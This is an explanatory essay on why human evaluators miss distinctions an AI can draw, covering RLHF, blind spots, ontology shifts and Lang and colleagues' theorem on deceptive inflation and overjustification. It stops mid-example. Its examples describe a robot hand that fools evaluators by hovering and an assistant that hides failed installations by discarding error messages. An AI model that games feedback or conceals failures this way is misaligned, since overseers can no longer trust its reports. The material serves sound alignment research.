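# Human Oversight of AI That Draws Distinctions Its Overseers Cannot

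## What does it mean for an AI to see differences its overseers cannot?

Developers use people's judgements of what AI systems do to train those systems and to decide how far to trust them. An *overseer* is a person or group responsible for judging whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable. An *evaluator* is an overseer whose ratings or comparisons developers use to train or test the system. This approach relies on evaluators to tell good behaviour from bad, which they sometimes cannot do even when the AI itself represents the difference.

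In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it "only appeared to be grasping it", according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Lang and Forré (2025) retell the case with a ball in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They write that evaluators sometimes believed the hand held the ball when it was only in front of it, and so gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

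On flat video from one camera, a robot hand that has closed its fingers round a ball looks like one that has stopped short of it. The *return* of a course of behaviour is its total value by the standard the AI should serve. Here, grasping the ball has a high return and stopping short has roughly none. A difference that changes the return is a *reward-relevant distinction*, and one that a given evaluator cannot draw is that evaluator's *blind spot*.

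The robot didn't need to be clever to do this. It found hovering by trial and error, evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The problem gets more serious when the AI does represent the difference. It can then reliably produce the good-looking outcome, even in new situations, and the system its overseers are judging contains the information they lack.

### How comparisons become a training signal

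The hand learned by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers fit a model of human preferences to people's comparisons of the AI's behaviour, then optimise the AI to score well on that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the method. The AI starts by acting at random. From time to time, the software shows an evaluator two clips of the AI's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator has four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) illustrates them with an Atari game.

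A separate neural network, the reward predictor, assigns a number $\hat r$ to each moment of behaviour. The method treats the totals as an explanation of the evaluator's choices. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, made up of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

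The software predicts that a clip whose total is one point above its rival's will win about 73% of the time. It adjusts $\hat r$ until such predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarding "can't tell" answers. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI to collect as much $\hat r$ as it can. The method takes little human time. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

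The method allows for random mistakes, which average out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, likewise describes RLHF as a way to infer an underlying utility function from noisy preference data. But the evaluators' mistakes about the robot hand were all in the same direction, so more comparisons from the same people and the same camera would only have reinforced the reward predictor's high scores for hovering. The "can't tell" button would not have helped either, because people who thought the hand had grasped the ball believed they could tell.

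Leike and colleagues report a similar-looking failure with a different remedy. When feedback stopped early in training, an agent playing Pong learned to bat the ball back and forth without winning or losing the point. The reward predictor overestimated the reward in situations on which no one had given feedback. An evaluator can correct this by continuing to give feedback during training. They consider it a strength of the method that a human can spot and correct undesired behaviour in this way, but this holds only for behaviour that the human can recognise as undesired.

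Developers of language models use the same idea. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pipeline in which they fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, fit a reward model to people's rankings of its responses, and then optimise the language model against that reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. In production they repeat the cycle, and AI judges can supply preferences too. One-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of comparisons, so they do not correct for anything the evaluators missed. People still do some of this work for the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

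Lang and Forré have a compact way of writing down what a return is and where evaluators go wrong about it. They assume that a person values a course of behaviour $\xi$ by adding up its features:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} [\lambda(\xi)](\omega) \cdot R(\omega).$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the high-level properties the person cares about, $\lambda$ gives the extent to which each is really present, and $R$ gives how much the person likes it. They call $\lambda$ the person's ontology. More loosely, an *ontology* is the set of concepts or variables a person or an AI uses to represent the world. Suppose "ball grasped" is worth 10 and "arm moves smoothly" is worth 1. If the hand hovers smoothly without grasping the ball, the return is 1. An evaluator who believes that the hand has the ball scores it at 11. This evaluator has exactly the right values but is mistaken about what happened, so asking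 evaluators to reflect harder on what they want would not correct the error.

### Not shown, not recognised, no concept

Evaluators miss differences for several reasons, and the reason matters because each calls for its own remedy.

The simplest reason overseers miss a difference is that nobody showed it to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users, who rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model read. The paper also describes a toy case in which an AI assistant installs software and can send error messages to a destination that discards them. A user who reads the clean log may then think a failed installation succeeded. In both cases the evaluator receives only part of the evidence, a condition called *partial observability*. The remedy is to show evaluators more, as OpenAI's researchers did for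 the robot hand when they drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. But real logs can run to thousands of lines, and an evaluator who is shown all of them may be no better off.

An evaluator can have all the evidence and still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré's example is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the evaluator can see every step but may lack the competence to say whether the proof is correct. Something like this happened in February 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) records that OpenAI first thought the model's attempt at problem 2, which it could read in full, was likely correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians, it concluded that the attempt was wrong.

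Laser scans give evaluators similar trouble. A LiDAR scanner, the laser range-finder on many self-driving cars, returns a cloud of points. Software can work on the coordinates directly, while a person sees a dense speckle. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a driving dataset, an automatic labeller sometimes mistakes points inside a tree canopy for poles or traffic signs, and annotators have difficulty spotting the error in a view of the full scene. They do better when they filter the display to one class of object at a time and when they check the points against six synchronised camera images. Filtering adds no information but the images do, so the difficulty comes partly from how the scan is displayed and partly from what it leaves out. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) reports that where laser returns are sparse, annotators have to extrapolate how far an object extends because the scan does not contain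 it, but even with dense returns two annotators may draw different boxes round the same car.

Expertise, time and tools help with recognition. One such tool is an automatic grader for competition proofs, which *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares with human experts. Across 14 AI models, the average grades from the grader and the experts correlate at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper also says the grader has the potential to catch nuances that people overlook, and recommends using it alongside human checking. The correlations cannot support the claim about nuances, because they measure how well the grader reproduces the experts' judgement. If the grader found a flaw that the experts missed, the disagreement would count against it.

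The hardest case is an evaluator with no concept for the difference. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) uses an example from developmental psychology. A young child watches someone pour the same quantity of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child saw everything relevant but lacks the adult concept of volume, so watching the liquid being poured again does not help. The child would therefore be a poor judge of whether juice had been divided fairly.

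Some machines may see differences that adults cannot, as adults see differences that a child cannot. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the program AlphaGo did so when it played move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say that no one yet understands the concept behind it. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of, though this is a conjecture about what went on inside the program. If it is right, an evaluator rating moves one at a time would have lacked the concept needed to see why this one was good.

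To test whether an overseer lacks a concept or has only failed to recognize an instance of it, we can point out the difference and see whether the overseer can check it. A mathematician who is told that line 14 of a proof does not follow from line 13 can check those lines. A child who has no concept of volume can't check the claim that two glasses hold the same volume, and has to be taught the concept first. To teach people a machine's concepts, Hewitt and colleagues propose to begin by coining new words for them.

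### The more familiar worry

People who write about AI and concepts often discuss the reverse problem, in which the AI fails to grasp human concepts. Rane and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They also cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which they say happened because the car lacked the concept of crossing a street without a crosswalk. Hewitt and colleagues draw human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, and the two problems come from the concepts that only one side has.

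Work on one side can leave the other untouched, and a formal proposal from robotics shows how. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, count a robot's representation $\phi_R$ as aligned with a person's representation $\phi_H$ when a simple transformation $F$ recovers the second from the first. Their measure of alignment is

$$\psi = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{T}\phi_R - \phi_H \rVert^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R),$$

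where the sum runs over situations, or sequences of them, and the last term, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer picks, penalises every extra dimension in the robot's representation. Apply it to the hand. An evaluator with a flat video represents the hand's position by two numbers, across and up. A robot that also represents depth has three. Drop the third and the evaluator's two come back without error, so recovery is perfect, and the penalty makes the three-number robot score *worse* than one that cannot perceive depth at all. The penalty is there for a good reason, which is to keep robots from latching on to irrelevant correlations like the snow behind the wolf. It makes sense where the person's representation already contains what matters for the task. For a blind spot it points the wrong way, because the extra dimension is the one that matters.

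An AI could understand the word "grasp" perfectly and still learn to hover if its evaluators reward hovering. White lines that help people judge depth do not help a classifier recognize wolves.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap will close by itself as AI improves. They argue that human and machine concepts may have seemed to converge while machines were catching up with people, but that machines that outperform people are likely to widen the gap, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what they cannot do. This is an argument in a position paper, and nobody has measured the gap. It also moves rather quickly from better performance to different concepts. A program can beat people by searching further with ideas they already have, and evaluators could then follow its work, slowly. The argument holds only if at least some superhuman skill rests on distinctions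 that people do not draw.

### Why a blind spot is invisible from inside

In all these cases, evaluators cannot give different verdicts on situations that look alike to them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents an evaluator as a partition, a division of all possible situations into groups whose members look alike to that evaluator. If $P(s)$ is what the evaluator perceives in situation $s$, then two situations $s$ and $s'$ belong to the same group exactly when $P(s) = P(s')$. The evaluator works out a verdict from what they perceive, so the verdict has the form $g(P(s))$ for some rule $g$. If $P(s) = P(s')$, then $g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$, so every situation in a group gets the same verdict. Care, intelligence and good values can all improve $g$, but they cannot make it give different verdicts within a group.

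Take four things that might happen in a clip of the robot hand, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Outcome | What happened | Return | What the video shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The hand holds the ball | 1 | Hand over ball |
| B | The hand hovers in front of the ball | 0 | Hand over ball |
| C | The hand is beside the ball, level with it | 0 | Hand and ball apart |
| D | The hand is beside the ball, nearer the camera | 0 | Hand and ball apart |

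An AI with the simulator's coordinates can tell all four apart, but the evaluator can only distinguish two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}. Merging C with D does no harm, since both are failures of equal value. Merging A with B creates a blind spot, because the evaluator must give both the same score $x$ for "hand over ball". The error is $|1 - x|$ on A and $|x|$ on B, and the two add up to at least 1 for every $x$. A low score underrates grasping. A high score overrates hovering and leads the evaluator to prefer B to C, although the two are equally worthless, so training then favours the hover.

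Evaluators' reports of where they are blind cannot distinguish A from B because, as Mahran points out, evaluators base those reports on what they perceive, which is the same in both cases. They may still have general grounds for doubt. Someone who knows that a single camera flattens depth can distrust every clip of a hand over a ball, including those that show real grasps. But that knowledge comes from outside the clips, and a person who lacks the relevant concept will not have it.

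The result applies to clips seen separately. Seeing A and B side by side is a third situation, and the partition of single clips doesn't determine whether an overseer could then tell them apart. Two paint samples that seem identical on different days, for example, may show an edge when they touch. RLHF does present clips in pairs, but Christiano and colleagues note that their clips almost never start from the same state. A grasp and a hover that differ only in depth would therefore hardly ever be paired, and even if they were, they might look identical on flat video.

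Real people are less consistent than the model, which assumes that a person always responds the same way to the same situation. An evaluator who notices the hover one time in five can sometimes tell A from B, so enough comparisons would contain a weak signal of the difference. An evaluator who can never tell them apart has to learn of the difference from someone or something that can, such as a colleague watching through a second camera.

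## How can a difference matter to people who cannot see it?

If an AI is meant to serve human values, a difference that no human can perceive may seem not to count. The robot hand's failure to grasp the ball clearly matters, because anyone who wanted the ball grasped could have moved the camera, seen that it wasn't, and been disappointed. It is harder to explain how a difference can matter to people when it stays hidden from every angle, or when they have no concept for it.

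Separating what people value from what they believe resolves part of this puzzle. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures barely cover. The person misses it and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the pictures include a news report of mass graves, the person ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. In fact, the person wanted there to be no genocide but was wrong about which worlds had one.

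Everybody has the concept of genocide and would recognise a genocide if they saw it. But a less familiar difference could matter to people in three ways. It may have later effects that they do recognise. It may determine whether a familiar concept applies, as when a thief swaps a diamond for a fake. Or it may be something they would care about if they came to understand it.

### Three hard cases

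Suppose two cups of well water look and taste the same, but one carries cholera, and the family that drinks from it dies within days. A villager who has never heard of germs would still care about those deaths, so an AI that could detect the bacteria and handed over the contaminated cup anyway would have failed terribly by the villager's own standard. Later effects fully explain why the difference matters here, and this explanation is the least disputable of the three because nobody's values have to change. In practice, though, an evaluator who rates the cup when the AI hands it over will give both cups the same score, and may never connect the deaths with the water.

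Suppose cooks boil an animal alive, and everyone wrongly believes it feels nothing. Its pain has no effect on human life, so later effects can't explain why it matters to the cooks. But if they already object to causing pain, and what the animal feels is pain, then they have made a factual mistake about something they already care about.

Putnam's well-known argument about the word "gold" in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) supports this way of thinking. He supposes a piece of metal that passed every test available to Archimedes, but that a modern laboratory can easily tell from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold. Putnam holds that he would have been wrong, because he used the word for whatever shares the hidden structure of ordinary samples, not for whatever passed the tests of his day. Suppose we melted the metal in front of him and it separated into two parts. He could see that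 it behaved unlike his other gold, and once we explained the difference in structure, he would surely agree that it had never been gold.

Putnam's argument is about what words refer to, but people do not always want the thing their word refers to. Someone choosing a ring for its colour may be happy with a fake. Putnam allows for something close to this. He says that which properties count as important depends on our interests, and that we may sometimes call a liquid "water" because we use it as water, whatever its chemistry. So a hidden difference in kind matters only to people who care about the kind. It seems safe to assume that people do care in the case of pain, since hardly anyone who objects to cruelty objects only to how it looks.

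*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the reverse of the cooks' case. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple, non-conscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Carlsmith treats this as a fairly ordinary mistake about means, because Alfred already wants to make a conscious animal happy and taking the robot to the park doesn't do that.

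The case of the boiled animal is harder if the animal's inner life is so unlike ours that "pain" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Then the only explanation left is the third, that people would care if they understood. Carlsmith calls the general view behind it idealizing subjectivism, which holds that a thing is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would value it after some idealizing process, such as acquiring full information. This explanation covers the most cases of the three, but it is also the least certain, because it depends on what people would think after a change that has not happened.

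The last case is a difference with no effect that anyone could ever notice. A jeweller swaps a wedding ring for a copy that matches it atom for atom, and dies without telling anyone. The owner wanted the original ring and is not wearing it. Putnam thinks it obvious that there are truths nobody can ever verify, and gives as a possible example that there are infinitely many binary stars. But a truth nobody can verify may also be one that nobody cares about. Few people have any stake in the number of binary stars, while the owner of the ring may care a great deal about its history. Others will feel that a loss nobody can detect is no loss at all, and it's hard to see what evidence could move either side. This disagreement matters less for the oversight of AI than one might think, because a difference that left no trace anywhere would be hidden from the AI as well. The case to worry about is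 one where the AI, like the jeweller, has made a swap that its overseers cannot detect, and remembers making it.

### What a value points to

The appeal to familiar concepts assumes that those concepts pick out something in the world. Wentworth's pointers problem arises because sometimes they don't.

Wentworth models a person as a textbook decision-maker whose model of the world is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. The person observes a few of these variables, such as the light reaching the eye, and infers the rest, called *latent variables*, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. The person acts to maximise the expected value of a utility function $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for the variables in the model and $u$ depends mostly on the latent ones. Nobody values patterns of light on the retina or positions of molecules for their own sake, and people had values long before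 anyone had heard of quantum fields.

People want the actual world to be a certain way, but they state what they want in terms of their own model of it. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI could do to satisfy this wish, or what satisfying it would mean. An AI that plans with the person's model will inherit the person's mistakes about what causes what, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to "ghost".

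The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what makes them correspond. Wentworth thinks it has an answer in at least some cases. "Tree", for example, names a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the next, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could find the pattern. Similarly, Putnam can say what Archimedes' word for gold referred to because ordinary samples of gold share a structure. He can't explain "ghost" this way, because there are no ghosts to sample.

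Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI. How serious it is depends on how many of the things people care about are real, like trees, and how many are not, like ghosts. Most everyday concerns, such as food, shelter and staying alive, look safe because they will survive any revision of physics. But some of the things people care about most, such as free will, may not be real.

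### When the ontology changes

A related problem arises when an agent's goal is defined in terms of its model of the world and the agent then gets a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. In one example, an agent with a classical model of physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which don't change with the model, but de Blanc objects that builders care about what happens in the environment, and that an agent may try to manipulate the readings instead of changing the environment.

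De Blanc's own method is to build a map $\phi$ from the new model back to the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, then the utility of a new state $s$ is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s'),$$

where $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability with which the map sends the new state $s$ to the old state $s'$. To choose the map, a program also builds a second one that runs the other way, and adjusts the pair until each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it in the new model. The two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show.

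De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the new right end to the old right end and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated goal was to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would have picked.

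The method would have worked less well if the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same map would then give full marks for the new second square and about half marks for the third. The goal of reaching the right end carries over cleanly partly because the agent can detect when it is there, and the method requires the two models to agree about what the agent observes. The inner squares look alike to the agent, so the method has less information with which to preserve a goal that depends on telling them apart. This is a problem when the differences that matter are ones people cannot see. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

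*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the example of an AI meant to make diamonds. Its programmer may define diamonds by carbon atoms, carbon atoms by protons and protons by quarks, without knowing whether quarks are made of anything smaller. People don't seem to need to know this to want a diamond. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you go on valuing it. Imagine a species that valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, the species would conclude that warmth had been this motion all along, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth.

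The rule helps much less when a concept turns out to cover more than one thing. If the same species had also counted the heat of chili peppers as warmth, it would have to decide whether it valued two things or had only ever valued one. The rule is also a recommendation rather than a requirement of logic, and Arbital concedes that an agent who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who kept caring. If people learned exactly what happens inside the boiled animal, they might find that "pain" had covered several processes, only some of which the animal has. They could not decide from the facts alone which of these to care about.

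### Leaving the hard questions for later

Perhaps an AI does not need to resolve any of this. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that honest answers to plain questions may be enough. Its term for this is *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. One such question is "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Narrow elicitation excludes questions like "Is this alien form of life morally valuable?" because answering them may take concepts that nobody has yet.

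They hope that plain answers will be enough to keep people safe until people are wiser and can take up the hard questions. Borderline cases should not matter much in the meantime, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

To show how plain answers could guide a powerful AI, they sketch a chain of delegation. Today I compare the versions of myself who might exist tomorrow, using the AI's honest answers about what happened to each. If one missed a meal and another ate, I would rather delegate to the one who ate. The AI then predicts whom that person would choose, and so on through a long line of delegates who understand more and more. The last one judges what the AI should do now, which gives me a say about things I don't yet understand. The scheme assumes that the AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers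 resources on their behalf, and that people are content for it to act on present moral views in the meantime. If the boiled animals do suffer, acting on present views means they go on suffering until some later delegate works it out.

Narrow elicitation is also incomplete by design. An AI that knows about viruses need not explain them to overseers who blame flu on miasma, or bad air. And if tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks for a random number, Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as an explanation. But if a machine had replaced the part of his brain that knows the capital of France, they would not accept "he learned it at school" as an explanation of how he can name it.

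Someone could exploit these gaps. In their example, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a person who saw it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person's thinking never looks wrong from the inside. They tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the person today. If the person comes to love paperclips in only one of them, the AI should distrust that one. But they recognise that the unusual future is sometimes the healthy one. Most possible mixtures of gases might slowly drive people mad, which would make ordinary air the exception. So they add a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to.

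Comparing futures works only if most of them agree, and Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that they would. Two versions of a person might learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with very different values. For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods but reliably turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may see it as brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. The question "What would I value if I understood more?" then has no single answer until someone decides whether understanding more includes reading the book. Asking which version approves of how it reached its values doesn't help, because both probably do.

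Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, since everyone makes choices today that shape who they will be tomorrow, and hopes for the best. That is partly right, but without AI nobody can foresee where each route leads. An AI that could predict which book leads to which values would also be choosing people's values when it chose what to show them. Carlsmith allows that the routes might lead to the same values, or at least to many of the same ones. Few of anyone's better-informed selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, for example, and they would presumably agree about the cholera too. Disagreement is more likely over cases like the boiled animal, where people need new concepts before they can judge at all.

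A mathematical treatment of human feedback has to define the return before philosophers have settled these questions. Lang and Forré stipulate a definition. The features in their formula for the return are idealised, so the evaluator may be unable to work out how strongly each one is present. A flawed proof therefore loses value for being flawed, whatever the evaluator thinks of it. In effect, the return depends on whether the evaluator's concepts really apply. This assumes that those concepts always have a definite application, which is not true of ghosts. Lang and Forré also fix the list of features in advance, so a difference that would matter only to someone with a new concept gets no weight unless it changes a feature already on the list.

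## What does an AI learn when its evaluators see only part of what it did?

Lang and colleagues used a definition of the return to compare what an AI's behaviour is worth with what its evaluators believe it is worth, and worked out mathematically which of the two RLHF improves.

They describe what happened as a sequence of states, $\vec s = (s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T)$. Each state completely describes the situation at one moment, including everything the evaluator cannot see. Each state has a reward, and the return $G(\vec s)$ is the sum of the rewards along the sequence. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. Chance also affects what happens, so one policy can produce many sequences. Its *true performance* $J(\pi)$ is the average return over all of them.

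The evaluator receives only an observation of each state. In the main results, a given state always produces the same observation, but different states may share one, as grasping and hovering do on flat video. After seeing the observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what happened. This can be any set of probabilities, so the model covers gullible evaluators as well as shrewd ones. The apparent return is the average of the true return over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened:

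$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s').$$

Suppose an evaluator sees the hand over the ball and thinks there is a 90% chance that the hand is holding it. If a grasp is worth 1 and a hover is worth 0, both have an apparent return of 0.9.

### How a belief becomes a training signal

The evaluator's choices follow the same kind of formula as in standard RLHF, with apparent returns in place of the reward predictor's totals:

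$$P(\vec s \succ \vec s') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s')\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means fewer random errors. The training software knows nothing about $B$. It assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and looks for a return function $\tilde G$ that would explain the recorded choices by the same formula, with $\tilde G$ in place of $G_{\text{obs}}$. With unlimited comparisons it can match the frequency of every choice exactly. Since $\sigma$ never gives the same probability for two different inputs, an exact match requires

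$$\tilde G(\vec s) - \tilde G(\vec s') = G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s')$$

for every pair. If we hold $\vec s'$ fixed and vary $\vec s$, we find that $\tilde G$ equals $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant. A constant doesn't affect which policy scores best, so the reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy with the highest *apparent performance* $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average apparent return of the sequences it produces.

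If the evaluator had seen everything, the same steps would have recovered $G$. The software has made no mistake in fitting the choices.

### Inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate a sequence too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\, G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big).$$

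The robot hand's evaluator overestimates a hover by 0.9 and underestimates a grasp by 0.1. The average overestimation and underestimation errors over the sequences that a policy $\pi$ produces are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$.

They then compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy, the truly best one, $\pi^*$. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes evaluators overestimate more than $\pi^*$ does and looks better to them, so that $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. It shows *overjustification* if it makes evaluators underestimate less than $\pi^*$ does but is truly worse, so that $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$.

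In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explained both ideas using the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. If the child sweeps dirt under the couch, that is deceptive inflation. If he carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents will see it, that is overjustification, because the detour slows the cleaning and his parents are trying to watch television.

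The central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy with the highest possible apparent performance and $\pi^*$ one with the highest possible true performance. If neither policy is best on both measures, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

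$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is worse, the right-hand side must be larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$. The left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which we can write as

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0.$$

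At least one bracket must be positive. If the left one is, overestimation has risen and the policy shows deceptive inflation. If the right one is, underestimation has fallen and the policy shows overjustification.

Suppose the robot hand's best attempts at grasping succeed 80% of the time and otherwise leave it visibly beside the ball, while hovering always looks like a grasp. Grasping then has a true performance of 0.8 and an apparent performance of 0.72, while hovering has a true performance of 0 and an apparent performance of 0.9. Hovering is easier, so its apparent performance is higher and training favours it. If the hand could grasp every time, the two policies would look equally good, the theorem would not apply, and training might settle on either.

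Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluators' error shifts in its favour by at least as much as its true performance is lower. Hovering's true performance is 0.8 lower, and the error shifts by 0.98, from an average underestimate of 0.08 to an overestimate of 0.9.

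The theorem is close to simple arithmetic. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, evaluators must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The two labels therefore cover more than their names suggest. Suppose there are four ways to repair a machine. An excellent repair worth 10 looks the same as a disastrous one worth −100, and a decent repair worth 5 looks the same as a poor one worth 3. An evaluator who thinks the possibilities equally likely in each case scores the first pair at −45 and the second at 4. The decent and poor repairs tie, so if the poor one also has a small chance of turning into the disaster, training picks the decent one. The evaluator still underestimates this repair, and the AI has made no special effort to inform anyone. Choosing it nevertheless counts as overjustification because, compared with the excellent repair, underestimation falls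 from 55 to 1 and true value from 10 to 5. Lang and colleagues give a case with this structure to show that how misleading a policy is and how good it is are separate matters.

### Hiding a failed installation

Their Example A assigns values to the outcomes in the software assistant case. The AI installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds, which has probability $p$, and −5 if it fails. The AI can also add an instruction that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way reduces the value to the user by a further $r$. A success appears in the log either way.

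The evaluator reads only the log. If it records the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, then either the AI stopped or it failed and hid the failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. Stopping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of $1 - 5 - r$, so the apparent return of a silent log is

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

An open failure leaves a message, and the evaluator correctly scores it at −4. Open and hidden attempts look the same and are worth the same when they succeed, so the choice between them depends on how a failure looks. Hiding looks better when $1 - p_H(5+r) > -4$, which is to say when

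$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who sees a 50% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will train the AI to conceal failures. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying openly has a true performance of 3.5 and appears to this evaluator as 3.5. Trying with errors hidden has a true performance of 3 but appears as 4.5. If the evaluator's estimate of that chance rises above 5/6, training selects the open attempt, which is also the truly best policy. The threshold is lower when the evaluator minds hidden failures more, and with $r = 5$ it is one half.

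The result is different when the installation is unlikely to work. Trying it is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 1/3, so with $p = 0.1$ the AI should stop after installing the drivers. With $r = 1$ the options compare as follows:

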